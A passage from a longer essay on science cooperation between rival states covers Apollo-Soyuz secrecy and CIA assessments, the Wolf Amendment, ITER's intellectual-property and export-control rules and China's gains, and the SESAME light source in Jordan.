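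Bushuyev's cover hid his employer, but the Americans could see his expertise and authority. He dropped part of the cover in May 1975, while showing a NASA delegation round Korolev's old cottage at the launch site. He mentioned that he had often stayed there and, when asked more, said that he had started working with Korolev soon after the war, on the launch vehicle for Sputnik. *The Partnership* calls this a rare insight, since the Soviets had said little about their careers throughout the project.

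The cover did little harm to the engineering, because Bushuyev could answer technical questions or find someone who could. But it meant the Americans were negotiating with an academy while a ministry they never dealt with made the decisions. Bushuyev often needed permission from people whose names and interests his partners did not know.

### What American visitors could see

Petrov told NASA in October 1973 that American specialists could visit the control centre, the cosmonauts' training centre at Star City and the Baikonur launch site "as necessary". The Soviets based access on the needs of the flight, much as the working groups had done with information.

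That month George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, toured the new control centre with some of his staff. A high brick wall surrounded the complex, and the entrances were heavily guarded. Inside, a technician typed "Welcome American colleagues" on a large screen. Pete Frank, who led the American flight-planning group, was struck by his hosts' openness. They answered questions about the equipment and offered to open any door in the corridor. He wrote in a memo, quoted in *The Partnership*, that he thought they were holding nothing back.

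Frank may have been right about the building he was in, but his impression is poor evidence about the rest of the institute. Under the order of the previous December, the ministry had prepared that building for foreign visitors and moved the defence work to where they could not see it, so his guides could open the doors without exposing any secrets.

Politics also limited hospitality. According to Jenks, the Soviets built a three-storey hotel with imported furniture beside the control centre for NASA's observers. The KGB and the Foreign Ministry then objected that Soviet observers in Houston had nothing as comfortable. The hotel closed to Americans, and NASA's observers got Soviet-made chairs and couches instead, which they did not seem to mind.

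The American crews spent eleven days at Star City in November 1973, watching lectures on Soyuz and practising in simulators. Their hosts gave them copies of the videotapes, illustrated scripts and recordings of conversations from an earlier flight. But they could learn only a limited amount on short visits with interpreters. In slides published by NASA, a member of the American mission control team recalled that about twelve working days on a trip allowed "an orientation and not a deep understanding".

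The Soviets showed the Americans Baikonur last. The American crews went there on 28 April 1975, less than three months before the flight, and saw the spacecraft and the launch pad. Flying back to Moscow that evening, they passed the lights of other pads and buildings for more than fifteen minutes. Stafford told reporters that the place made Cape Kennedy look very small. Low came in May, shortly after sixteen American specialists had finished testing the radios there. He asked how many rockets had taken off from the pad and received two answers, 100 and 300.

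NASA also refused advance notice of a launch. Before the rehearsal flight of December 1974, the Soviets offered to tell NASA the launch date five days ahead so that American stations could practise tracking the craft, but later added that NASA must keep the date from the press. According to *The Partnership*, Glynn Lunney, NASA's technical director, replied that he would rather receive nothing until either side could release it. The Soviets telephoned Houston after the launch, and the tracking still went ahead. Lunney's refusal avoided a promise that NASA's tradition of public information would have made hard to keep.

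### Objections in Washington

NASA kept the CIA informed from early on. In December 1971 it sent its *Summary of Results of the Joint US/USSR Working Group Meetings* (1971) to the CIA's assistant deputy director for science and technology. American intelligence could therefore follow the talks without attending them.

The best-known opponent of the flight was William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin who chaired the subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. He thought it put American lives at risk for vague diplomatic benefits. In April 1975 a Soyuz on its way to a space station failed during launch, and the crew survived an emergency landing. Proxmire counted some sort of failure on five of eighteen flights since 1967, two of them fatal, and asked the CIA to assess the danger.

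Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, briefed the subcommittee in secret on 4 June. According to the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), he expected very few technical benefits for the United States and said the flight's value was political. Although Apollo was far ahead of the Soviets' own craft, he thought they would gain little too, because so much about it was already public. He expected their main advantage to be "exposure to the more efficient U. S. training procedures".

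When Senator Walter Huddleston asked whether the project might give away classified technology, Duckett replied that NASA was taking all necessary precautions. The CIA's record of the meeting does not list them. But some of NASA's earlier choices had limited the risk, whether or not they were meant to. NASA had kept most shared design work to the docking mechanism, supplied radios from a programme that was ending, and put off agreeing requirements for the Space Shuttle, its next spacecraft, until its own plans were clearer.

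Duckett did not change Senator Proxmire's mind. On 2 July Proxmire published part of his testimony, in which Duckett doubted that Soviet controllers could manage two missions at once. A Soviet crew was already aboard a space station and would still be there when Leonov and Kubasov took off. NASA replied that each mission would have its own control centre and team. Stafford later said that he had never known Proxmire to worry about aerospace safety before and thought the senator simply opposed space flight.

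On 14 July, the day before the launch, Proxmire issued another list of objections, which *The Partnership* reprints. He said it rested on CIA data. He claimed there had been "some technology flow to the Soviet Union" and that future joint missions could bring more, but he did not name any technology. Like Duckett, he thought the Soviets had gained mainly by learning methods, but he meant American management and how to run a space programme, whereas Duckett meant training.

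Much of what both men described was tacit knowledge, and Soviet engineers had time to pick it up in Houston. In January 1974, 35 Soviet specialists came for working meetings, and some of the communications engineers stayed until April. Lunney compared the early meetings to breaking in a new contractor who did not yet know how NASA worked.

### What the Americans learned

American visitors studied Soviet sites closely. Frank's memo on the control centre gives the number of desks, the area in which Soviet stations could reach a spacecraft, and the computers' storage, which totalled about nine megabytes across three machines with sixteen memory drums each. He noted that the centre had to send commands to Soyuz through remote stations. He suspected that the equipment, though well made, could do less than NASA's.

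At Baikonur, Low learned how workers assembled the rocket on its side and how it left the pad without clamps to hold it down while the engines built up thrust. He received another detailed account of the April launch failure, including why the version chosen for the joint flight should not fail in the same way. The astronauts learned that ground controllers could fly much of a Soyuz mission automatically, while the cosmonauts mostly monitored the systems.

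The hosts had chosen to show or explain all of this. Some of it was probably new to NASA but not to American intelligence, which had watched the Soviet programme for years with satellites, radar and listening stations. Duckett told the senators that most of his briefing came from "extremely sensitive sources", so the CIA did not depend on Low's travel notes.

In 1976 the Smithsonian's new National Air and Space Museum in Washington displayed an Apollo docked to a mock-up of a Soyuz. The Space Review reports that members of the intelligence community came to the museum one evening and measured the Soyuz. Analysts could use the measurements to check estimates of size made from photographs or radar. The article gives no source for the story, so it is less reliable than the account of the ministry order.

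If the account is true, this was a small case of diversion by the Americans. The mock-up was in a Washington museum where anyone could look at it, and the visitors broke no rule by measuring it. But the Soviets had spent years keeping Americans away from their missile engineers, and they had presumably not agreed to the exhibit to help the CIA interpret its pictures.

### Who gained more?

NASA probably learned more about the other side's programme than the Soviets did, because it had known less at the start. Soviet engineers could read about much of Apollo in public sources, while NASA had waited more than two years for a clear account of what killed the Soyuz 11 crew. The Soviets probably gained more in working methods, as Duckett and Proxmire both expected. It is hard to judge how much these methods helped them, since a method that worked in Houston might not suit a Soviet ministry.

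The ministry's order could even have helped to spread those methods. It took engineers off military work only while they were on the project, so any who later returned to missiles could have taken with them what they had learned from NASA about planning, testing and training. Although the order protected Soviet secrets from Americans, it would not have stopped Soviet engineers from using American methods in military work. Neither Duckett nor Proxmire identified a case of this, and Duckett spoke before the flight, so he could only estimate its effects.

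Soviet officials also wanted equality with the United States, and the docking unit gave them a visible form of it. Jenks sees it as a mechanical version of Soviet foreign policy, in which two different systems could meet without either having to change. Many Americans, however, saw the flight as a giveaway. They assumed that any Soviet gain was an American loss, and were little impressed by the care taken to make the two sides equal.

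Jenks concludes that the docking design worked as engineering but could not repair relations between the superpowers. He draws heavily on memoirs by Syromyatnikov and other Soviet participants, which may make their motives look kinder than they were. But he also describes how hard both sides competed for advantage. The Soviets arranged for the crews to meet first in the Soviet spacecraft. When the hatch opened, the Americans hung back and invited the cosmonauts into the docking module, and the famous handshake seems to have happened at the threshold.

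The political benefits did not last. The Soviet design bureau proposed a second joint flight for 1976 or 1977, and the two countries discussed docking an American shuttle with a Soviet station. Relations then worsened, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, and neither flight took place. The engineers had shown that rivals could share dangerous equipment without revealing everything behind it, but they could not control whether their governments would want to do so again.

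### The docking design and the Wolf Amendment

American and Russian spacecraft next docked in the mid-1990s, and the two countries have since run the International Space Station together for more than two decades. Jenks writes that the docking mechanism Syromyatnikov and his American colleagues developed became universal and is still used to link spacecraft. The Soviets had built a site away from their secret ones to test the joint equipment, and they kept it and used it for later international missions.

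The United States has taken a different approach to China. Since 2011 Congress has made NASA's annual funding subject to the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman who introduced it. NASA may not spend the money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites, unless Congress specifically authorises the activity or NASA certifies it. To certify an activity, NASA must consult the FBI and confirm that there is no risk of transferring technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security, and that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses. NASA and China can still both take part in multinational projects.

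Apollo-Soyuz might not have passed this test. Duckett expected the Soviets to learn something from American training, and Proxmire believed they had already obtained some technology. In 1975 the government could accept a small Soviet gain for the sake of better relations. Under the Wolf Amendment, before NASA's engineers could begin designing a docking ring with China, the agency would have to either certify that training methods had no bearing on security or ask Congress for permission.

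## ITER: a fusion reactor built in parts by seven members

The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA but not the US Department of Energy, which is building the ITER fusion reactor with China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. The project goes back to the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international work on fusion. Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States designed the reactor, and all seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006.

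Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity. Construction began in 2010, and the members have twice postponed the start, originally planned for 2018. Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026) puts full scientific operation in the mid-2030s.

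### Why magnetic fusion was open to sharing

Governments at first kept magnetic fusion secret, partly because a working reactor would give off neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov described Soviet experiments in a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain then made most of their work public at a 1958 conference in Geneva. Their machines were still far from producing useful energy. Physicists also learn little about the hydrogen bomb from holding a thin gas with magnets, because the bomb crushes dense fuel in an instant.

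Fusion research that uses lasers or huge pulses of electric current to compress small pellets of fuel stayed close to weapons work. ITER uses neither method. Goodrich (2025), in *Fusion and China’s Quest for Energy Independence*, explains that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory leads this research there, and quotes a Chinese review that lists simulating nuclear explosions as one aim of the research.

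Some of what ITER needs is still sensitive. Its fuel will include tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that weapons designers use to increase the power of nuclear warheads, so equipment for storing and purifying tritium is dual-use. Future power plants would need to make tritium from lithium-6, which is also an ingredient of hydrogen bombs. According to a commission of the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American think tank, only China and Russia now produce enriched lithium, though China may be importing it from Russia.

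### Paying with parts

The ITER Organization's *ITER Members* puts Europe's share of the construction cost at 45.6 per cent and each other member's at 9.1 per cent. Members contribute about nine-tenths of this in kind, as finished components or services instead of money. Each works through a "domestic agency", which hires companies at home. The members agreed the value of each part in advance, so a member whose factory overspends pays the extra cost itself. The split between cash and in-kind contributions varies from year to year. In 2024 members contributed 386 million euros in cash and 216 million in kind, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025).

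Three countries shared the work on the central solenoid, a column of magnet coils in the hole of the doughnut. ITER's engineers in France set the specifications. Japan made 43 kilometres of niobium-tin superconductor for it, as Down To Earth's *The world’s powerful device being built in France reaches an important milestone* reports, and sent it to General Atomics in California, which wound it into coils. Niobium-tin becomes superconducting only after weeks in a furnace and is then brittle, so the company had to wind each coil first, bake it, and then add the insulation without bending the conductor out of shape. It tested the coils and shipped them to France.

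The Japanese suppliers learned to make the conductor in bulk, and the Americans learned to wind and bake it without needing to know how to make the wire. ITER's staff, who come from all seven members, needed specifications, test results and handling instructions for both stages. A Chinese engineer on the magnet team could therefore learn what the coil had to do and how well it performed without seeing either factory.

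India both designed and made its largest part, the cryostat. This steel vacuum shell, 30 metres high and wide, encloses the whole tokamak. ITER-India, part of a government research institute, designed it, and the company L&T Heavy Engineering manufactured it.

Several members wanted to make the same parts because each hoped to build fusion power stations later. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma. The first of Europe's five sectors arrived in October 2024. Six members made conductor for the largest magnets. A single supplier for each part would probably have been cheaper, but then only one member's industry would have learned how to make it.

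As with the Apollo-Soyuz docking units, engineers had to agree on how the parts would fit together, but each partner made its parts at home. ITER's members went further and promised to share much of the knowledge behind the parts.

### The rules on intellectual property

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the full agreement. Article 10 commits ITER and its members to "the widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate. ITER must publish its scientific results, but may first take a reasonable time to protect them, for example with patents.

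An annex separates "generated" intellectual property, which comes out of work on ITER, from "background" intellectual property, which a member or supplier already had or developed outside the project. What the other members may do with it depends on the purpose:

| Type of knowledge | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member | Free, permanent licence | Owner must offer a licence, but may charge | Owner is encouraged to make deals |
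| Background, built into a part and needed to build, run or repair ITER | Free, permanent licence | Owner must use "best efforts" to license it or supply the part | Owner is encouraged to share |
| Background that is also a trade secret | Owner must use "best efforts" to license it or sell the part | Same "best efforts" duty | Owner is encouraged to share |

Suppose a Korean company invents a better way of welding while making a sector of the vacuum vessel. A Chinese state laboratory can use the invention in fusion research without paying. A Chinese company that wants to build fusion power stations can get a licence, but may have to pay for it. A Chinese shipyard has no right to a licence, although the Korean company can sell it one.

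Suppose the weld also depends on a heat treatment that the company has kept secret for years. ITER may use the treatment free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep it confidential. Other members can only ask the company to license the treatment or sell them the same part.

ITER Organization's *Intellectual property* explains that suppliers must declare their background knowledge during contracting. Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, describes a database in which domestic agencies and contractors record their declarations, inventions and licences, so that other members know what they can ask for. Specialists from every member have met each year since 2009 to discuss it. A model contract from Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency, passes the "best efforts" duty on to companies. ITER owns whatever its own and seconded staff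 invent.

The annex covers only documented know-how. It has no rules for tacit knowledge, such as what an engineer learns over five years of getting other countries' components to fit. A company can control its written procedures, but ITER's members have not agreed on any limit to what ITER staff may use from memory when they go home.

### Peaceful use and export licences

Article 20 requires members to use any material, equipment or technology they generate or receive under the agreement "solely for peaceful purposes". This is broader than JINR's rule, which covers only research results. Members also may not pass them to anyone else for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful purposes. But Article 20 provides for no inspections, and it does not restrict how members use anything they developed independently. A government accused of using an ITER welding method in a submarine could answer that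 its own engineers had developed it independently.

Under the same article, nothing in the agreement requires a member to transfer anything in breach of its own export-control laws. This rule overrides the annex, so the United States can refuse to send ITER a drawing that the annex requires it to share if sending it would break those laws.

*Export Control* (Maas, 2013), a set of slides by the ITER official who handled the subject, describes how the controls work in practice. When a part or document needs a licence, the exporter's government may ask for an end-user certificate, in which the recipient declares who will use the item and for what. By December 2013 ITER had issued 20 certificates and received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions. A working group of the ITER Council includes members and their export authorities, but it cannot interfere with a national decision. ITER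 also has an internal export control board, which includes France as the host state.

A certificate covers how an item is used, but the US re-export rule also covers whether a Chinese engineer at ITER sees it. A member can reduce the problem by delivering a closed unit with operating instructions but no manufacturing details, much as NASA did when it supplied finished radios for Soyuz.

This is harder with tritium equipment. ITER has to satisfy French nuclear safety law, and the annex requires suppliers to let ITER use even their trade secrets when regulators need them. If a national export authority still blocked the export, the members would have to negotiate or change the design.

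### Who works at ITER and who chose them

The ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2025* (2026) counts 1,092 staff at the end of 2025. Another 219 people were "project associates", whom institutes in the member countries assign to ITER for up to six years.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Staff | Share of staff | Project associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.6% | 684 | 62.6% | 25 |
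| Russia | 9.1% | 103 | 9.4% | 16 |
| China | 9.1% | 100 | 9.2% | 15 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 73 | 6.7% | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 58 | 5.3% | 5 |
| United States | 9.1% | 42 | 3.8% | 0 |
| India | 9.1% | 19 | 1.7% | 152 |

The other 13 staff came from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Only five of the 1,092 were formally on secondment. The associates are in a similar position to those five, and India sends most of its people as associates.

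Members nominate candidates for staff posts, and the director-general appoints them, except for senior staff, whom the ITER Council appoints from the director-general's proposals. Every member sits on the Council. Article 7 requires the director-general to choose by qualification while keeping the distribution of posts roughly in line with contributions. In 2025 ITER hired 58 new staff from 3,386 nominated applications. This gives the director-general much more choice than Howard Raiffa had at IIASA, where the Soviet side offered him a short list. But a government can presumably still keep someone out by not nominating them.

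Staff have contracts of up to five years and may not take instructions from any government, but ITER cannot easily detect whether they do. An engineer who hopes to return to a state laboratory also has good reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

### Why Russia stayed after 2022

Russia remained a full member of ITER after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, although CERN ended its agreement with Russia, and Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR. According to the annual report of the ITER Organization (2025), Russians made up 8.5 per cent of staff at the end of 2024. Their share had risen to 9.4 per cent a year later.

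The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Adding such a procedure would require an amendment ratified by every member, including Russia. To end their cooperation with Russia, CERN's member states needed only to give notice that they would not renew an agreement.

The in-kind system also protects Russia, because the other members would have to replace its parts. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general, said in St Petersburg in December 2026 that the project was impossible without Russia. Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on the news agency TASS, adds that some Russian components have no equivalent elsewhere. Bécoulet was speaking at a Russian congress and needs the parts, so he had reasons to be polite. Still, finding a new maker for specialised components would probably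 delay a project that is already many years late.

At the same congress Mikhail Kovalchuk of the Kurchatov Institute announced that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management. The Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik reported this in *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), which lists 25 systems that Russia is supplying, with more than 50 institutes and companies involved. The greatest benefit for Russia was reportedly a superconductor industry of its own, which it would keep even if it were expelled now.

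### Did China gain the most?

People who work at ITER say that China has learned a lot there. Bécoulet told Xinhua that China had started with tiny laboratories and very little know-how and had become one of the world's leaders in fusion. Richard Pitts, an ITER physicist, told the New York Times (in an article carried by the Deccan Herald as *Clean limitless energy exists*) that China had learned a great deal from the project and was using that knowledge to make its own advances. Both men know the Chinese programme at first hand, but they have an interest in showing that members benefit.

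China's work for ITER has given it many chances to learn. It supplies superconductors, cables and magnets. In 2024, ITER switched to the Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei as the supplier of frames for equipment in the vacuum vessel's openings, according to slides from KIT (2025). China Nuclear Power Engineering is a major partner in the consortium that holds one of ITER's largest assembly contracts. This contract may teach China more than supplying any single component, because assemblers handle parts from every member and see what goes wrong when the parts are joined.

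But China was working on fusion long before it joined ITER. ChinaTalk's *All In On Fusion* dates its first large tokamak to the early 1980s. Another, EAST in Hefei, began operating in 2006, the year the members signed the ITER Agreement, so its builders cannot have learned to build it by making ITER's parts. China also got help directly from other countries. It developed its most modern tokamak in close cooperation with France, and The Wire China's *China and the U.S. Take Split Approach to Fusion* reports that Americans helped build many of its facilities in the 2010s. As with Soviet aid to the Chinese bomb project, this direct help makes it hard to say what ITER contributed.

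China has also spent heavily at home. The Special Competitive Studies Project estimates that it has invested at least 6.5 billion dollars in fusion infrastructure since 2023, and perhaps as much as 13 billion. In 2025 the government and private investors put 2.1 billion dollars into a new state-owned fusion company, about two and a half times the US Energy Department's yearly fusion budget. CRAFT, a test centre in Hefei, has around 20 test stands, which World-Energy says cover technologies including magnets, heating and tritium. The head of the Hefei institute told Nuclear Engineering International that a giant magnet coil for CRAFT used only Chinese products. Supplying ITER may have helped Chinese companies learn to make such materials, but China itself paid for the coil and the centre.

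Two of the Chinese advances that most worry Americans owe little to ITER. Energy Singularity, a Shanghai start-up, built a magnet very similar to one that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems had described in published papers. Both magnets use high-temperature superconductors, whereas ITER's main coils use older materials such as niobium-tin. China's large new laser facility at Mianyang follows the example of Livermore, where in 2022 a fuel pellet first released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it.

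Other members besides China also gained. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) says that the European agency alone has put more than 7 billion euros into the fusion supply chain since 2007, through contracts with over 2,700 European companies and laboratories. Every member has the same rights to ITER's intellectual property, but the United States has made less effort to use them. In 2018 a National Academies panel noted that the United States was the only member without a national plan for the further research a power reactor would need (AIP, *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER*). It also has fewer than half as many staff at ITER as China.

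China may well have made better use of its ITER membership than any other country, but nobody has measured this. Its own spending explains at least as much of its progress as membership does, since other members had the same access and built more slowly.

Most of the knowledge transfer that Pitts and Bécoulet describe was permitted. ITER's members intended Chinese engineers to learn on the project and Chinese laboratories to use its results. Copying the secret recipe for Japanese wire from ITER's files and taking it to Hefei would be a leak, but neither man alleges anything like that.

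Diversion to military use is a more realistic worry. World Nuclear News' *World's largest toroidal field coil box delivered* reports that the methods used to make a huge steel magnet case for China's own fusion programme could also serve aerospace and shipbuilding. Members could reuse skills gained from making ITER parts in the same way, which would be legitimate for a civilian ship but would break Article 20 for a warship.

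### American calls to limit cooperation

Since 2025, some American proposals have aimed to outspend China on fusion, while others have aimed to reduce contact with it. The Special Competitive Studies Project's commission, co-chaired by two senators, called for 10 billion dollars for fusion, a yearly intelligence assessment of rivals' programmes, and a voluntary scheme to protect American fusion companies from cyber theft. A bill to provide the money followed in September 2026, as the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act* (2026) announced.

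The limits on contact began with conferences. Bécoulet saw no Americans at the International Atomic Energy Agency's fusion conference in Chengdu in October 2025. Three researchers told the New York Times that the Energy Department had discouraged US scientists from going. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the department to restrict Chinese access to its national laboratories. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits in the 2025 financial year, across all subjects. In August 2026 the US government proposed a rule that could sharply restrict federally funded research with China, according to the state-owned China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026).

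Laban Coblentz, an American who advises ITER's leadership, told Asia Times that he wants his own country to win the fusion race but expects that "ultimately, we are all going to build plants globally". Others quoted by the outlet want Europe to side with the United States to keep China from controlling a new source of energy.

Keeping Chinese visitors out of American laboratories would not change what China can learn at ITER. The agreement has been in force for more than ten years, so any member except Europe can now leave. If the United States left, it would still owe its full share of the construction cost, so much of the money it might hope to save is already committed. ITER took about 30 per cent of the federal fusion research budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. Both countries would keep the licences they already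 held, but the United States would lose its vote, its posts and its right to new results, while China would keep all three.

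## SESAME: a Middle Eastern light source shared by states without diplomatic relations

SESAME (Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications in the Middle East) is a light source at Allan, north-west of Amman in Jordan. Unlike ITER, it has members that do not have diplomatic relations with one another. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise the government of Cyprus. The other members are Egypt, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority.

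### What a light source does

A synchrotron light source sends electrons round a ring at almost the speed of light. Magnets bend their path, and the turning electrons give off intense light, from infrared to X-rays. Pipes called beamlines carry this light to experimental stations, each equipped for a particular technique. Researchers put a sample in the beam and measure how it absorbs or scatters the light to learn what elements the sample contains and how its atoms are arranged.

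SESAME's ring is 133 metres in circumference and runs at 2.5 billion electronvolts. *SESAME* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025) describes research done there. One group measured copper in ancient human teeth to see how early metalworking affected people's health. Another showed that X-rays could make it possible to read papyri too fragile to unroll. Others have studied battery materials, catalysts, and polluted soil beside a Jordanian steel factory.

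The ring contains no nuclear fuel and cannot make useful amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium. The accelerator runs on electricity, which a solar plant has supplied since February 2019. One news report of the opening in 2017 wrongly called it nuclear-powered.

Some of the techniques are dual-use, since an engineer could use the same X-rays to examine a missile alloy or a uranium compound. But dozens of other light sources offer these techniques, and textbooks explain them.

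### Why UNESCO and Jordan

SESAME's founders modelled it on CERN because CERN had brought European countries together after the Second World War. In 1995 Egyptian and Israeli officials met at Dahab, on the Red Sea, and declared support for Arab–Israeli cooperation in science. Two years later BESSY I, a light source in Berlin, was about to close. The German government agreed to give it away if someone else paid to dismantle and move it. SESAME eventually used parts of BESSY I to feed electrons into a larger ring of its own.

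In 1999 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, hosted the meeting that set up SESAME's interim council. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *中東における実験科学及び応用のための放射光国際センター(SESAME)規定* reproduces SESAME's Statutes in full. Under them, a government joins by notifying UNESCO's director-general, so Iran could join without signing anything beside Israel. The Statutes list the Palestinian member as the "PLO for the benefit of the Palestinian Authority", which avoided the question of whether Palestine was a state. UNESCO has one vote on SESAME's Council, the same as each member.

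Jordan won a competition against five other countries to host the laboratory. It had diplomatic relations with all the other founding members, so their scientists could expect to be able to enter the country. Herwig Schopper, the Council's first president, said that Jordan "is guaranteeing that everyone can enter" (*Progress and problems with Middle East light source*, Physics Today, 2007).

According to the same article, 35 Iranian scientists missed a meeting of future users in Alexandria in November 2006 because Egypt did not issue their visas, although the Egyptian organisers had already paid for their hotel rooms. Egypt's science minister called it a misunderstanding and said the Iranians should have applied two or three months ahead. Reza Mansouri, one of Iran's representatives, replied that the Egyptian office in Tehran had asked for 30 to 40 days' notice and that the scientists had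 applied 40 days ahead. He boycotted the next Council meeting.

The Council then told organisers of future meetings to give participants information about visas. If Mansouri was right, this would not have helped the Iranians, who had followed the advice they received. Jordan's guarantee was more useful, but it covers only entry to Jordan, so scientists can still be kept away if their own government won't let them leave or if war closes an airport.

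### Staff and visiting users

SESAME has a small permanent staff, about 40 people in 2020 according to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva. Each member has up to two delegates on the Council but only one vote. The Council approves the staff regulations and appoints the director by a two-thirds majority. The Statutes themselves set no national quotas for staff and do not require the director to choose from lists supplied by governments. At IIASA, Howard Raiffa had to choose Soviet researchers from such lists. SESAME's members also promise not to try to influence the staff in their work.

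Most scientists come to SESAME as visitors. According to slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, a typical user was expected to visit two or three times a year, for a week or two each time. This is long enough to learn how to run an experiment but not how to build the equipment. The permanent staff learn much more, because they keep the machine running and help one group of users after another.

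Users compete for time on a beamline. CERN (2016) announced that the first call for proposals was open to good science from anywhere, and SESAME now issues two calls a year. In the eleventh, for April to September 2026, it advised applicants to talk to the beamline's staff before applying. Ankara University's *SESAME Call for Proposals Announcement* (2025) passed this call on to Turkish researchers. After an initial check, an independent international panel scores each proposal. SESAME's *General Information*, a guide to one of the beamlines, lists what strengthens a proposal: a new scientific question, a clear plan for the samples and equipment, and a good chance of publishing the results in a highly cited journal. None of these criteria concerns the applicant's nationality or employer.

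In SESAME's first call for proposals, 19 of 55 won beam time. The panel now receives about 150 proposals every six months and accepts 50 to 60 per cent of them. Lausi and colleagues count 1,038 proposals from 45 countries over eight years. By late 2025 the total was 1,158 from 47 countries, according to Petra, Jordan's state news agency. These totals cover only applications, so they do not show how often Iranians and Israelis have been in the building in the same week.

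A Turkish consortium paid for the newest beamline and runs it. Part of the beamline's time is reserved for users from Turkey, which gives a member a reason to invest, since its own scientists are sure to benefit. But if other members did the same, each country's scientists might increasingly work at their own beamline, and scientists from rival states would have fewer reasons to meet.

### No secret research, but no limit on later use

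Under its Statutes, SESAME "shall not undertake classified work for military purposes or other secret research". IIASA had the same policy. The Statutes also require SESAME to publish its results or make them generally available, but set no deadline. They leave the rules on intellectual property and industrial interests to the Council.

SESAME's founders banned military secrets from the laboratory but set no peaceful-use rule like those of JINR and ITER. They did not ask members to promise to keep what they learned there out of weapons.

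Suppose an Iranian metallurgist wins beam time to study how a nickel alloy cracks in power-station turbines. She publishes the results, and a missile factory in Iran later uses them to choose a better alloy. This would not break any of SESAME's rules, and the factory could have read her paper even if she had done the work at the synchrotron in Grenoble.

Iran's plan to build its own synchrotron, the Iranian Light Source Facility, is a more realistic example of scientists taking knowledge home from SESAME. Javad Rahighi, who later led that project, chaired SESAME's training committee in 2006 while he was head of the neutron physics group at Iran's atomic energy agency. He probably learned a lot there about what a new light source needs and how to prepare people to use it. SESAME's rules allowed this, since training scientists and engineers from the region is one of its stated purposes and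 the Statutes don't require them to use that training in Jordan. Accelerator builders also publish most of their designs, so Iran had other ways to learn.

Some of SESAME's engineering could be useful for more than light sources. Its ring needs a very good vacuum, for instance, and so do the centrifuges that enrich uranium. But Iran was running thousands of centrifuges years before the ring started up, so Iranian engineers probably learned nothing important about enrichment from SESAME.

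Much of the equipment and training came from Europe. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and a group of German research centres each donated a beamline, and other parts came from Britain and Italy. The donors still had to obey their own export laws, because the Statutes do not exempt them. For any part subject to American export controls, the US re-export rule would also apply if someone in Jordan showed an Iranian colleague how to make it. Donors could limit this risk by sending finished instruments, as NASA did with its radios for Soyuz.

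The OPEN SESAME programme sent people to train at European laboratories. ALBA (2017), the Spanish light source that ran its fellowships, described the programme's purpose as helping researchers from all eight SESAME members, including Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency says it had by then helped train dozens of scientists for SESAME.

Lausi and colleagues report no misuse of this knowledge. Their article is weak evidence that none occurred, because Heuer is president of the Council and a laboratory's leaders are unlikely to discuss spying or diversion in a profile of their own laboratory.

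### The killing of two Iranian physicists

Spies would have found little of value in SESAME's laboratory, but a great deal in what some of its Council members knew. SESAME (2009), a list of Council members from that September, includes the chairman of Egypt's atomic energy authority, the acting president of Turkey's, and senior officials of Jordan's and Pakistan's. Rahighi was an adviser to the Iranian delegation. Israel sent two university physicists, Moshe Paz-Pasternak and Eliezer Rabinovici.

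The list also names Masoud Alimohammadi, one of Iran's two delegates, and Majid Shahriari, an adviser. Within fifteen months both men were dead.

Alimohammadi was a physics professor at the University of Tehran. Physics World's *Fear grips Iranian academics* reported that a bomb attached to a motorcycle killed him on 12 January 2010 as he left home for work. Shahriari, a nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University, died in an attack in Tehran on 29 November. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived an attack the same day.

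The Iranian government chose Alimohammadi as its representative at SESAME in 2008, according to the Committee of Concerned Scientists. Shahriari had the lesser role of adviser, although Physics World has described both men as Iran's representatives. Neither can have done experiments there, because the first users did not arrive until 2018.

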